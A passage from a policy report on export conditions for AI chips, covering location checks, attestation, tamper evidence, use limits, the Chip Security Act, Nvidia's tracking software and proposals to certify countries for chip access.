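Burga cites as precedent a 2016 BIS rule that exempted sensitive data from normal export restrictions if companies encrypted it to a high standard. All the major American cloud providers now offer services that meet this standard, and some advertise it. This is good evidence that an exemption can create demand for security. But strong encryption was already widely available in 2016, whereas some of the chip features still have to be invented.

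CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), which Burga co-wrote, argues for using export policy to get chipmakers to fund that research. Nvidia, AMD and Intel have the necessary engineers and designs, but they have little reason to spend money on controls that few customers want. If the Commerce Department promised to exempt chips with defined features from new restrictions, the research would protect future sales. CNAS would reserve public money for riskier research that companies are unlikely to fund. In October 2023, BIS had already asked for ideas for hardware that could limit the training of dangerous models and suggested that it might exempt chips with such hardware.

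The hard part is defining the features before anyone has built them. Burga would have BIS state its security goals, let companies propose designs, and require them to prove those designs through independent testing and simulated attacks. This spares BIS from writing a bad specification, but it brings back the uncertainty that discouraged data centres from investing. A company could spend $50 million on a design and have BIS reject it. Location checks avoid most of this problem, because BIS could publish a fixed test for them.

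The opportunity for this proposal has passed. The November 2026 rule removed the small-order exception, as Holland & Knight note, and exports to most countries now need no licence, so BIS has no requirement to waive for them. BIS could still exempt certified chips from the rule's licence requirement for Brazil and four South-East Asian countries, all four of which were on Burga's list.

### How the features work and how ready they are

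Ansari grades hardware mechanisms on a four-point scale. "Currently deployable" means a working prototype or product exists, and "near-term" means engineers could build one without fundamental research. A mechanism that "requires R&D" is plausible but has no working prototype, and a "speculative" one is only a concept. In the table, the grade for limits on use is the one Ansari gives on-chip metering. The other grades apply Ansari's definitions to what companies have built.

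| Feature | Kind of condition | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Location check by signal delay | Diversion | Currently deployable |
| Attestation of hardware and software | Mainly security; could support the others | Currently deployable for the chip's own configuration |
| Tamper evidence | Security; the other features depend on it | Probably near-term against smugglers, further off against states |
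| Limits on use | Diversion, or safety if tied to tests | Requires R&D |

**Location checks.** BIS had suggested these checks in the AI Diffusion Rule. Because no signal travels faster than light, the time a chip takes to answer a trusted server sets an upper limit on the distance between them:

maximum distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

Suppose a server in Singapore sends a message to a chip and receives a reply 8 milliseconds later. Signals in optical fibre travel 200 kilometres per millisecond, so the chip is within 800 kilometres, half the round trip. Some radio links are faster, but even at 300 kilometres per millisecond the limit is 1,200 kilometres. The chip could therefore be in Kuala Lumpur, Malaysia, about 300 kilometres from Singapore, but not on the Chinese island of Hainan, which is nearly 2,000 kilometres away.

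Congestion and indirect cables can make a chip seem farther away than it is, but they can't make it seem nearer. If the same chip took 25 milliseconds to reply, it could be up to 2,500 kilometres away at fibre speed, and the checker could not rule out Hainan without trying again or using a closer server. The check is harder near a border. Hanoi is less than 200 kilometres from China, so a chip there would have to answer a server in the city within 2 milliseconds.

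A smuggler can take a chip offline, but BIS would then know which chips to look for. Faking replies for thousands of chips would be much harder, according to rebuilding.tech, and perhaps feasible only for a state. Even accurate replies don't identify a chip's user, so a chip in Johor would pass every location check even if a company in Beijing used it all day.

**Attestation** relies on a secret key that the maker places in the chip. The chip uses the key to sign a record of the hardware and the loaded software. A verifier checks the signature and compares the record with an approved version. This helps protect model weights, since an operator can refuse to load them onto a machine with altered software.

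Checking a chip's signature also makes inspections harder to fool, because a replica server cannot produce the signature of a genuine chip. US prosecutors allege that smugglers used replica servers to deceive inspectors while diverting about $510 million of equipment to China in a few weeks of 2025, according to Exame's *Nvidia exige rastreamento de chips para novos parceiros no Sudeste Asiático* (2026).

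Attestation could eventually support a safety condition. A data centre might use it to prove that it runs the model version that testers approved, or a developer might use it to prove how much computing power went into training without revealing its code. But Ansari places cryptographic proof of training among the least mature mechanisms, so a regulator could not rely on it yet.

**Tamper evidence.** A seal or enclosure around the sensitive parts of a chip can show that someone has opened it, or erase the key when they do. Ansari argues that governments should settle for detecting interference, as nuclear inspectors do, rather than demand unbreakable hardware. Detection only works if an inspector can visit and the owner has something to lose. Burga adds a useful test for certification: removing the protection should take time or money for every chip, so that a smuggler cannot find one trick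 and apply it to thousands. CNAS warns that today's commercial features are not usually meant to withstand well-funded attackers with physical access to the hardware.

**Limits on use.** Under "offline licensing", a chip needs a digital licence that covers a certain amount of work, after which it slows down or stops until the owner obtains another. A second method allows fast connections only within a small group of chips. Buyers could run finished models or do other scientific work but could not combine the chips into a cluster large enough to train a leading model. Indian engineers got round the supercomputer controls by combining chips.

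Offline licensing depends on a meter that the owner cannot alter. The H100 already has counters that track calculations and data transfers, but engineers designed them to find faults, and Ansari considers them the weakest option against a hostile owner. Other designs spread thousands of small security circuits across the chip or put a separate guard processor in a sealed enclosure. Ansari cites an estimate that on-chip mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop fully, and that it would take another four years before enough chips had them.

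BIS could use such licences to enforce a safety condition, for example by renewing them only after the developer has tested its model for dangerous capabilities. People would still have to design and judge the tests, because a meter counts calculations and does not measure how dangerous the resulting model is. A safety condition would also need the least developed of the chip features, since those closest to deployment are suited to enforcing conditions on security and preventing diversion.

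### The Chip Security Act

Congress has taken up the most mature features, mainly to stop smuggling. Representative Bill Huizenga introduced the *Chip Security Act* (Office of Rep. Huizenga, 2025) in May 2025. Its findings suggest that better chip security could bring foreign partners "streamlined and larger shipments", much as Burga proposed. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a lighter version 42 to 0 in March 2026, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026). That version did not require companies to install location tracking or a remote off switch.

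In June, Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, offered similar text as an addition to the annual defence bill. Within a year of enactment, the Commerce Department would have to require a "chip security mechanism" for AI chips exported to any foreign country, including allies. The mechanism could be any of the following:

- regular audits or inventories at the buyer's site
- regular statements from an American company, or another that the department considers reliable, that all the chips are accounted for
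- location checks by signal delay
- another method that gives the department significant confidence that nobody has diverted the chips to a forbidden country

These are all diversion conditions, and a buyer could meet the first two with unmodified chips. The text also states that it does not direct the department to require an off switch or physical changes to a chip for location checks. The department could later require stronger mechanisms, but the chipmaker would get no automatic reward for building them. The text directs the commerce secretary to develop incentives for the industry to adopt the mechanisms, but does not specify the incentives. The secretary must also report any recommendations for more flexible controls on chips that have the mechanisms.

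The June text is also weaker than the committee's March version, which *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes at length. The March version obliged the department to require the mechanisms "to the maximum extent practicable", but the June text obliged it only to follow its own recommendations. The June text also made it optional to report chips whose location nobody could confirm. The department could waive any requirement that placed an undue burden on American competitiveness if foreign rivals were selling enough chips without such mechanisms. It would first have to give Congress 30 days' notice and a quantitative analysis.

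Rehman, a blogger who claims no legal expertise, objects that "periodic" inspections need not be random or at short notice. The objection is sound, given that CNAS describes a smuggler who installed 2,400 chips in a Malaysian data centre to satisfy inspectors, then shipped them to China. Rehman also complains about the deadlines. The May 2025 version would have required the first mechanisms within 180 days, half the time the later texts allow, and stronger ones might now take four years.

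*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that lawmakers circulated revised versions in November, so the final wording may differ again. On 3 December, the last committee chairman whose approval was needed agreed to include the measure in the defence bill, with changes that people familiar with the talks called minimal. Eastland describes the requirement as "a location tracking or inventory monitoring mechanism", which suggests that buyers could still comply without new chip features. Congress had not yet voted on the bill.

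### Nvidia's tracking software

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia and AMD belong, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia representatives had privately said to him, "yeah, of course we can do this", as relayed in Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when the magazine asked for confirmation.

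Nvidia had announced a suitable product, Fleet Intelligence, in December 2025, and made it generally available in May 2026. Customers install the open-source program on their servers, where it reads data such as temperature, power use and workload and sends them to Nvidia's cloud service. The delay in communication can indicate which country a chip is in. The program works on the Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200, and on the newer Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, but only Blackwell and Vera Rubin support attestation, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026).

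At first it was optional for customers. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reports that by early November, cloud companies in the region had to enrol to become official Nvidia partners, a status that brings preferred access to scarce chips. On 30 November Nvidia extended the requirement to all "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI computing power) outside the United States. They must be able to prove the identity and location of their chips during BIS inspections. Nvidia also promised to make its own visits after delivery.

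Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 chips, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. That is a twentieth of CNAS's estimate of H200 sales alone. Nvidia has announced no deadline and no penalty for refusing.

The timing suggests that pressure from Washington influenced Nvidia more than any promise of easier exports. Nvidia announced the tool seven months after Huizenga introduced the bill, and made it compulsory for neoclouds the day before Jensen Huang began testifying to Congress about chip smuggling. That pressure came from the Megaspeed affair as well as the bill. Nvidia is also checking its own customers. In early November Huang said that the company had "counted every one" of Megaspeed's chips, and within weeks BIS put Megaspeed on the Entity List. BIS evidently did not consider the count enough, though the listing does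 not show that the count was wrong.

Three other suppliers that develop location technology, GeoComply, Multibeam and Fortaegis, wrote to congressional leaders in support of the bill. They said that reliable verification would speed up export approvals and increase chip sales, and acknowledged that they would benefit, according to an NBC report relayed by the Russian state outlet Sputnik (2026). Their letter shows that the bill had begun to signal demand for such technology before it became law, though it does not show that their products work.

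### New weaknesses, foreign trust and cost

Any added feature gives hackers something new to attack. CNAS accepts that a bad design can be worse than none and cites the Clipper chip, a US National Security Agency device with a built-in back door for officials. Location checks are easier to defend, because the server measures only how long a reply takes and gains no control over the chip. Nvidia says Fleet Intelligence can read data but cannot change how the chip works. Operating licences are riskier, because an attacker who stole the key for issuing them might unlock smuggled chips, and one who blocked renewals could shut down a customer's business. CNAS points out that renewals would also make owners install security updates, but having one key control many chips would still be dangerous. Foster nevertheless plans a bill next year that would require advanced chips to have an operating licence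 before they could connect.

Foreign buyers may suspect a back door even where none exists, as China's inquiry into the H20 showed. Burga replies that signal delay reveals only an area tens to hundreds of miles across, and nothing about the customer's work. That is a fair defence of the method, but Fleet Intelligence also sends Nvidia information about how heavily its customers use their chips. A foreign government might object to an American company holding those records. The June text would let the Commerce Department adapt the rules for countries with strict data laws, and officials could reduce suspicion further by letting a local body run the timing server. CNAS argues that broad export bans also drive buyers to other suppliers. A Malaysian company that must otherwise wait for a licence may prefer a location check.

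Costs seem manageable for the simpler features. Location checks use functions that advanced chips already have. Ansari cites a metering design with 10,000 security circuits of fewer than 40,000 transistors each. Together they would take up at most 400 million of an H100's 80 billion transistors, or 0.5 per cent, though that excludes design costs and any loss of speed. In *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), the Congressional Budget Office expects BIS to need ten more employees, at a cost of $12 million up to 2031. It puts the cost of the bill's private-sector mandate below $214 million a year, but this covers only a duty to provide information. It did not count the security mechanisms because it treated them as conditions of a licence that companies already needed. That reasoning is now weaker, because most destinations have needed no licence since November.

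Security requirements are hardest to apply to chips that are already abroad. Owners can choose to install Fleet Intelligence on an H100 bought years ago, but a smuggler will not. The June text would apply when someone exports a chip or transfers it within a foreign country, so an owner who kept using one would have no new duty. Nvidia can refuse to sell that owner more chips, which matters to a neocloud that wants to grow but not to a company that buys from smugglers. Features that require new hardware would take even longer to have an effect, because they would reach data centres only as operators replaced old chips.

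## Proposals to certify countries and restrict trade with the rest

A chip can report its location, but someone still has to make developers test the models they train on it. Several researchers propose giving governments that job and using trade restrictions to make sure they do it. Countries with adequate AI regulation could buy advanced chips and sell AI products abroad. Other countries would lose access to the chips, to foreign markets for their AI products, or to both.

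These proposals include safety conditions, which the US rules on chip sales lack. No government has adopted any of the proposals, so the only evidence is the arguments for them and the record of similar schemes for nuclear technology, aviation and banking.

### An organisation that certifies countries

Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, proposed a scheme that would work as follows:

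1. Governments agree on minimum standards for civilian AI and set up an International AI Organization to maintain them.
2. Each country writes the standards into its own law and appoints a regulator.
3. The organisation examines the law and the regulator's ability to enforce it, then certifies the country. It does not certify companies.
4. Certified countries ban imports of goods that embody AI from uncertified ones.
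5. They may also stop exporting specialised chips and other AI inputs to uncertified countries.
6. After a notice period, the organisation can make both bans a requirement for certification.

The standards could require three kinds of licence, which together would cover safety, security and chip diversion. A developer would need one for each model trained with more than about 10^24 operations, and would have to describe the data and hardware in advance and have the model's risks evaluated. The developer would also need a company licence, which would depend on its security and past compliance. A data centre with more than about 1,000 AI chips would need the third kind, and would have to account for its chips, protect models from theft and turn away unlicensed developers.

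At the training speed assumed earlier, 1,000 H100s would reach 10^24 operations in 29 days. The AI Diffusion Rule's controls on model weights started at 10^26 operations, a hundred times as many. The 2023 threshold would now probably cover many developers whose models are far from the most advanced, but the proposal allows it to be changed.

Certifying countries rather than companies has the practical advantage that the most advanced developers would show their models to their own government, not to international inspectors who might pass secrets to a rival. Some secrets could still leak through the standards themselves. The organisation would need to know how efficient the latest algorithms are, for example, to set a sensible threshold. Small countries that cannot afford a specialised regulator could ask the organisation to inspect their companies, but would still have to impose any penalties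 themselves.

The sixth step addresses a common weakness of international agreements. Countries lose trade when they punish a country that breaks the rules, so each government would prefer to leave it to others. If the ban is already in a country's law, and the country would lose its own certificate by repealing it, the government punishes by default. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that if one of the largest markets left, other countries would have less reason to stay, and their departures could cause the compulsory version of the scheme to collapse.

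### When joining pays

An example with three countries and invented figures shows how the incentives work. Country A is a large market and makes the advanced chips. Country B earns $6 billion a year by selling AI products to A and $2 billion by selling them to C, and A's chips are worth another $3 billion a year to it. Country C, which is smaller, earns $1 billion from sales to A and $1 billion from sales to B, and A's chips are worth $0.5 billion to it. Meeting the standard would cost B $5 billion a year in regulation, delays and abandoned products, and would cost C $2 billion.

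| Situation, with both bans in force | Yearly loss from being outside | Yearly cost of meeting the standard | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| B, when only A is certified | $9 billion | $5 billion | Join |
| C, when only A is certified | $1.5 billion | $2 billion | Stay out |
| C, when A and B are certified | $2.5 billion | $2 billion | Join |
| B, if it finds other customers and another chip supplier | $4 billion | $5 billion | Stay out |
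| B, if A leaves and only C remains | $2 billion | $5 billion | Leave |

B joins because it depends on A, and C joins because B has joined. If the bans were optional and B kept buying from C, C would lose only $1.5 billion by staying out, so it would not join. Compulsory bans therefore matter most for countries like C, which trade too little with any one member for that member's ban alone to make them join.

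In the fourth row, B can sell half of its A-bound products elsewhere, and another supplier's chips give it $2 billion of the $3 billion. B then doesn't join, and without B, neither does C. The last row shows how the scheme could collapse after a large market leaves. Once B also leaves, C has no certified partner and no reason to keep paying.

Suppose C could also earn $1 billion a year by hosting developers who want to escape the rules elsewhere. Joining would then cost it $3 billion, more than the $2 billion cost of an import ban by A and B, so it would stay out. A ban on chip exports would end the hosting business, because developers would have no advanced chips to use in C. Joining would cost C $2 billion again, less than the $2.5 billion cost of staying out, so it would join. A chip ban is therefore the better tool against a country that profits from weak regulation, and an import ban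 against one that sells AI products.

### Access to chips in return for regulation

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes using only chip exports for enforcement. An international AI agency would set safeguards for the most advanced models and check whether countries met them. Under a Secure Chips Agreement, supplying countries would refuse to export large quantities of the best AI chips to any country the agency had not found compliant.

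To comply, a country would first need a national system of regulation. Developers would notify their government before a very large training run, protect the model weights and share the results of safety tests. Regulators could later require a risk assessment in advance and block the release of a model that failed independent tests.

The agreement would grow out of export controls in four phases. Suppliers would first give each advanced chip a unique identity and record its owner in a registry, which could start with reports from only six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. In the second phase, they would add random audits and a chain of custody that made the last recorded holder responsible for a missing chip. In the third, they would add security features to the chips. Suppliers would not withhold chips from countries outside the agency's system until the fourth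 phase. Belfield expects the process to take years or decades.

The agreement would need few members to start, because the essential suppliers are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. By comparison, each item that nuclear suppliers control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. Chips also go out of date within a few years, so a buyer that wants to stay at the frontier has to keep buying from the suppliers. Belfield accepts that the plan would be much less attractive if developers learned to build leading models with fewer chips, or with chips spread over many sites.

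Some of the policies that these proposals would build on have been withdrawn since 2024. An American executive order then required developers to report very large training runs, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The United States has no federal licensing system for advanced models and would probably fail the test it would apply to other countries. It would also have to restore the worldwide licence requirement that it abolished in November 2026.

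O'Keefe (2024), in *Chips for Peace*, adds benefits for poorer members. The title echoes "Atoms for Peace", Eisenhower's 1953 speech about sharing civilian nuclear technology under international control. Members would commit to regulating their most advanced AI, sharing its benefits and keeping high-risk AI out of the hands of non-members. Benefits could include subsidised use of AI models, help in adapting them to local needs, reserved computing capacity or cash. The receiving countries would help design the terms from the beginning.

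| | Certification scheme | Secure Chips Agreement | Chips for Peace |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a country must do | License large models, their developers and data centres; possibly enforce both bans | Regulate frontier AI and track advanced chips | Regulate frontier AI, share benefits, restrict non-members |
| Who sets the standard | The new organisation, with regulators and companies | The AI agency, building on summits and national safety institutes | Member governments, through a central organisation |
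| Who verifies | The organisation checks governments; governments check companies | The agency, first from documents and later by inspection | International inspectors, other members, and powerful states using their own intelligence |
| Penalty | Loss of customers, and possibly of chips | Loss of advanced chips | Expulsion, with loss of chips and frontier software |

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) proposes using similar controls to stop training above a set amount of computation, at least temporarily. This goal is stricter than certification, which lets a country train any model its regulator has licensed. It would also be easier to verify in one respect, because nobody would have to judge whether a model is safe.

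### What happened in nuclear trade, aviation and banking

The Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids its members to export nuclear material or processing equipment to states without safeguards from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the body that inspects civilian nuclear sites. In 1992 the Nuclear Suppliers Group, an association of exporting countries, began to require safeguards on all of a buyer's nuclear activities, with an exception for the recognised nuclear powers. India, which had tested a bomb in 1974 and never joined the treaty, went without most nuclear imports for decades, but it built its own reactors and kept its weapons. In 2008 the group exempted India from the full requirement after India agreed to open its civilian reactors, but not its military ones, to inspectors.

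Pressure from suppliers got inspectors into part of India's nuclear programme but did not get India to accept the standard, and the suppliers eventually made an exception because they wanted the trade. A country with a large AI market could expect similar treatment. Verification also took time. Belfield notes that the IAEA's model inspection agreement came thirteen years after the agency's founding, and Iraq hid nuclear sites that were discovered only after the 1991 Gulf War.

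Civil aviation comes closest to certifying countries. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, audits how well governments oversee their airlines and airports, and publishes the results. It cannot ground an aircraft, but the US Federal Aviation Administration can bar a country's airlines, even well-run ones, if that country's oversight falls short.

After the UN agency audited Kyrgyzstan in 2016, experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States trained officials there, and France, Britain and Singapore contributed courses. The agency later declared a significant safety concern resolved. The case suggests that pressure works better when combined with help, but it does not show how much each mattered. Trager and colleagues also note that accidents worldwide fell from 41 in 1944 to 23 in 2019, while passenger numbers rose many thousandfold. Better aircraft and navigation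 must account for much of that improvement.

The Financial Action Task Force publishes "grey" and "black" lists of countries with weak controls on money laundering and terrorist financing, which makes banks wary of customers there. According to figures cited by Trager and colleagues, 76 per cent of countries complied with its 40 recommendations in 2022, up from 36 per cent in 2012. This is the best evidence among the precedents that governments change their laws to avoid exclusion. However, nobody can measure money laundering well enough to know whether it fell too. An AI organisation could face the same problem if many countries passed the laws it recommended but few had regulators able to evaluate AI systems.

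The task force tries to look beyond the text of the law by assessing eleven practical outcomes, such as whether the authorities use their powers effectively. Trager and colleagues want a similar assessment for AI. They also cite a study that found treaties with a trade component are much more likely to achieve their aims. This may be partly because governments accept trade penalties only in agreements they already intend to keep.

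All these schemes benefited from agreement among the main powers, which wanted fewer countries with nuclear weapons and safer aircraft. A scheme for AI would lack this advantage, because the main powers are rivals in AI and each may suspect that a standard is meant to slow it down.

### Certifying against an unfinished standard

O'Keefe concedes that what the safety standards should require is still an open question, partly because researchers do not yet know how to control advanced systems reliably. A certificate issued now could give false assurance or reflect only how closely a country had copied American or European law.

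Proposals usually start with what people can already check. An assessor can find out whether a developer tested its model for help with biological weapons, whether the regulator saw the results and whether it had the power to stop the release. Aviation auditors similarly assess a government's oversight without inspecting every aircraft. Belfield would use RAND's five security levels to assess the protection of model weights. But no AI company had reached level 3 in 2024, so requiring that level or higher would have excluded every country with a leading developer.

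Al Ramiah and colleagues doubt that tests can be the main trigger for restrictions, because tests miss dangers that nobody has thought of. They prefer a limit on computation, which regulators would have to revise as algorithms became more efficient. The amount of computation is a good basis for deciding which models to examine more closely, but a poor one for calling a model safe. A first certificate would be more honest if it covered the country's testing and security procedures and left the regulator to judge each model.

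### Trade law and hidden AI

World trade rules generally forbid governments to discriminate between foreign suppliers, but they make exceptions for measures that protect life, health or essential security. A trade restriction may have to pass a "necessity test", which considers four things:

- how important the public interest is
- how much the measure contributes to it
- how severely it restricts trade
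- whether a less restrictive alternative is reasonably available

Trager and colleagues think their proposed bans would probably be allowed under trade law if the bans reduced the risks effectively and followed an international standard. This seems right for chips, because the security exception covers action that a government itself "considers necessary" and advanced chips can serve military purposes.

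The import ban is harder to defend. If a furniture maker in an uncertified country designs a chair with the help of an AI model, the chair is no more dangerous than any other, and critics could reasonably ask why the importing government did not restrict the model instead. Trager and colleagues say only that the exceptions "can arguably" cover how a product was made. Investment demands like those in the Gulf agreements would weaken the case further, because a government that accepted money for data centres in place of better regulation could hardly claim that its ban was necessary for safety.

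Customs officers could not recognise the chair either. Forestry has a similar problem, because sustainably harvested wood looks like any other wood, so the Forest Stewardship Council's auditors follow certified timber from owner to owner. The same method could work for a licensed AI model that a company sells to known customers. It would fail for a model whose weights anyone can download, and it would be very expensive for goods with thousands of parts from different suppliers.

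A narrower import ban could cover AI models and the services built directly on them, but not goods such as furniture, cars and medicines. Officials would know who the sellers were, and the link to safety would be clear, but the ban would threaten less trade. In the invented example, if only a third of B's sales to A were AI services, an import ban alone would cost B $2 billion instead of $6 billion, and B would stay out. Adding the chip ban would raise B's loss by $3 billion to $5 billion, leaving it indifferent between joining and staying out.

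### The complaint of a suppliers' cartel

A few rich countries would decide who deserved computing power, and their own companies would gain from keeping competitors away. Belfield expects such a system to be criticized, as the Non-Proliferation Treaty has been, for dividing the world into countries allowed a dangerous technology and countries denied it. Saudi Arabia and the UAE, which buy many chips but have little regulation of advanced AI, might object most.

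Three papers from 2026 support this complaint. *Hardware is an AI Ethics Problem*, based on an expert workshop, warns that high costs and export restrictions lock poorer and smaller countries out of AI. Workshop participants wanted governments to guarantee access. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* reports that only 27 per cent of people in low-income countries use the internet, and that weak infrastructure also limits these countries' role in making the rules. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* adds that the organisations that control computing power also decide what others build and evaluate.

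Most of these countries cannot afford large chip purchases, so a ban would take little from them at first and give them little reason to join. Offering a benefit could change that. When only A was certified, Country C was $0.5 billion short of wanting to join, so subsidised computing worth $0.6 billion a year would have brought it in before B joined.

*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) proposes that development banks or special funds start by paying for chips with built-in verification in public services such as health care, farming advice and schools. It would pair the chips with local institutions able to test models and audit the chips' records. It would also make export permission depend on safety, extending the logic of the validated end-user programme. This would give poorer countries something useful before asking them to regulate models they do not build.

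O'Keefe warns that a country given hardware could leave the agreement and keep the chips. Suppliers could instead rent out computing power and cut it off if the country broke the rules, but the country would then depend on them even more. Shared ownership is a compromise between the two. European governments already pool publicly owned supercomputers through EuroHPC, which now also offers them for AI training. A similar regional centre in Africa or South-East Asia could serve many users under one security standard, and no single member could leave and take the chips.

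Trager and colleagues want countries with and without advanced AI industries on the organisation's board, and suggest reserving some seats for the most advanced, as the IAEA does. They also discuss a smaller club of allies, which could agree faster and share secrets more easily but would have less legitimacy elsewhere. A club of suppliers could start the ban on chip exports quickly, but an import ban needs members with large markets, and the EU and China are two of the largest.

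### China and the talks agreed in 2026

China is the hardest case for every version of these proposals. In response to the charge that the Secure Chips Agreement is hostile, Belfield argues that it would at least offer China a path to advanced chips if others could verify its assurances. But Belfield also expects the verifying agency to consist of US allies, so China would have to accept the judgement of a body in which it had no vote.

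The offer has also lost value. In January 2026 the United States opened a route for H200 sales without asking China to regulate its AI, and Beijing then held back most of the imports. A government that turns away permitted chips to support its own industry is unlikely to change its laws to get better chips, though Blackwell chips would be more tempting than H200s. O'Keefe leaves membership open to debate and warns that the agreement would be seriously weakened if China built an independent chip industry and did not join. China could then supply the countries that had refused certification, as the alternative supplier did for B in the example.

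The two governments have started to talk about AI safety without any such bargain. At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, they agreed to a new round of talks (Chow, 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). AI also came up in trade consultations in September (China Daily, 2026, *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues*). When President Xi visited Washington later that month, the two sides agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue on risks and benefits. The White House called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said it would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

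None of this certifies any country or makes chip sales depend on safety, but the dialogue could produce shared testing methods and some domestic regulation, both of which certification would need. Before the November meeting, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. Shared methods would make it easier to agree on a standard later. The regulation would come from the incident channel. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government would first have to make its large AI companies report serious incidents, and that the two would then have to agree on which ones to pass on.

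Trade penalties could put these talks at risk. Mint's *US-China AI hotline* reports that the September summit also produced a $30 billion arrangement to reduce tariffs, and that the governments had extended their trade truce by two months beyond 10 November. An import ban on Chinese AI products would break that truce. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, said an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

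Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed to draw up an action plan for a stable relationship, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026). The meeting does not seem to have produced a common testing standard. If the dialogue does produce one, each country could write it into its own licences and import permits without waiting for an international organisation or letting the other judge its laws.

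## What the cases share and where they differ

Governments have attached many conditions to AI chips since 2022, but hardly any concern the safety of AI models. The table compares the main attempts, including those that never took effect.

| Case | Kind of condition | Imposed by | Who checks | Binds after delivery? | What the buyer gained | Did behaviour change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supercomputer safeguards | Diversion, backed by security | United States, with Japan | US officials, sometimes the buyer's government | Yes | A supercomputer | Yes at one Indian site, but India also built its own machine |
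| AI Diffusion Rule | Security and diversion | United States | Accredited assessors and BIS | Yes | Purchases above the country cap | Little sign of it in four months |
| Gulf agreements | Security, diversion and investment | United States, and Microsoft by contract | US officials, by mostly secret methods | Yes, though less clearly since July 2026 | Up to 35,000 GB300s per company, then licence-free sales to G42 | Yes, G42 dropped Huawei equipment and built a secure environment |
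| Worldwide draft of March 2026 | Security, diversion and investment | United States | US inspectors | It would have | Large orders | No, officials withdrew it |
| January 2026 rule on H200s | Diversion, with loose security | United States | A laboratory before export, mainly the exporter afterwards | On paper | H200s | No public sign of it |
| November 2026 rule on remote access | Diversion | United States | Chip suppliers and data centres | Yes, even if only the use changes | New chips, or permission to keep Chinese customers | Too early to tell |
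| Malaysia's permit rule | Diversion | Malaysia | Officials, from exporters' notices | Only when chips leave | Permission to re-export | Apparently not in at least one case |
| China's demand for proof | Security | China | Regulators, with no published test | Unclear | Access to Chinese customers, for Nvidia | Nvidia denied having back doors, and officials steered buyers away |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Security | European Union | Manufacturers and national authorities | Yes, through updates | Access to the EU market, for manufacturers | Too early to tell |
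| Chip Security Act | Diversion | Congress, if it passes the bill | Chipmakers, auditors and BIS | Yes | Possibly easier exports | Nvidia began to require tracking software |
| Country certification | Safety, security and diversion | A proposed international body | That body and national regulators | Yes | Chips, and in one version export markets | No government has adopted it |

Only the proposals for country certification contain a safety condition. The clearest change in behaviour came from G42, which had no good alternative to American chips, expected US officials to examine its site, and wanted to keep buying for years. Few other buyers were in that position. Whether a condition works seems to depend on how much leverage the seller has, whether anyone can check compliance, and how long the rule lasts.

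### Leverage: who else can supply the chips

The United States and China control about 90 per cent of the computing power behind the most advanced AI systems, according to *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026). The research firm Bernstein estimates that China had 14 per cent as much AI computing power as the United States in 2025, according to the Wall Street Journal, as cited in UDN's *華為逆襲 AI晶片出貨拚倍增* (2026). Together, these figures imply shares of about 79 per cent for the United States and 11 per cent for China, though the two estimates may not count the same machines.

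For a buyer whom Washington refuses, the number of chips other suppliers can deliver matters more. Huawei expects to ship about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, twice as many as in 2025, according to UDN. Nvidia's best chips have about four times the computing power of Huawei's best, so even if Huawei shipped only its top model, those chips would equal only about 375,000 of Nvidia's best. The Abu Dhabi campus alone would have room for more than six times that number if G42 completed it.

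Most of Huawei's chips will stay in China. The company is exploring markets such as Malaysia and Egypt, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026). But Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026) reports that Huawei planned to make only about 750,000 of its main 950PR chips in 2026, fewer than customers wanted, and that their price had risen by about 20 per cent. SMIC, the Chinese company that makes them, gets far fewer working chips from each silicon wafer than TSMC does. Foreign customers also take a legal risk by buying from Huawei, because BIS warned in May 2025 that using its Ascend AI chips "risks violating" US export rules, according to Mondaq.

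This shortage may not last. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, told investors that a lack of factory capacity would hold back Chinese AI chips from 2026 to 2028, but he expected clear relief in about five years. Chinese manufacturers plan to increase their output of advanced wafers from about 30,000 a month in 2025 to more than 500,000 by 2030. Reaching even half that target would increase output about eightfold. American leverage outside China is therefore probably strong for the next two or three years and uncertain after that.

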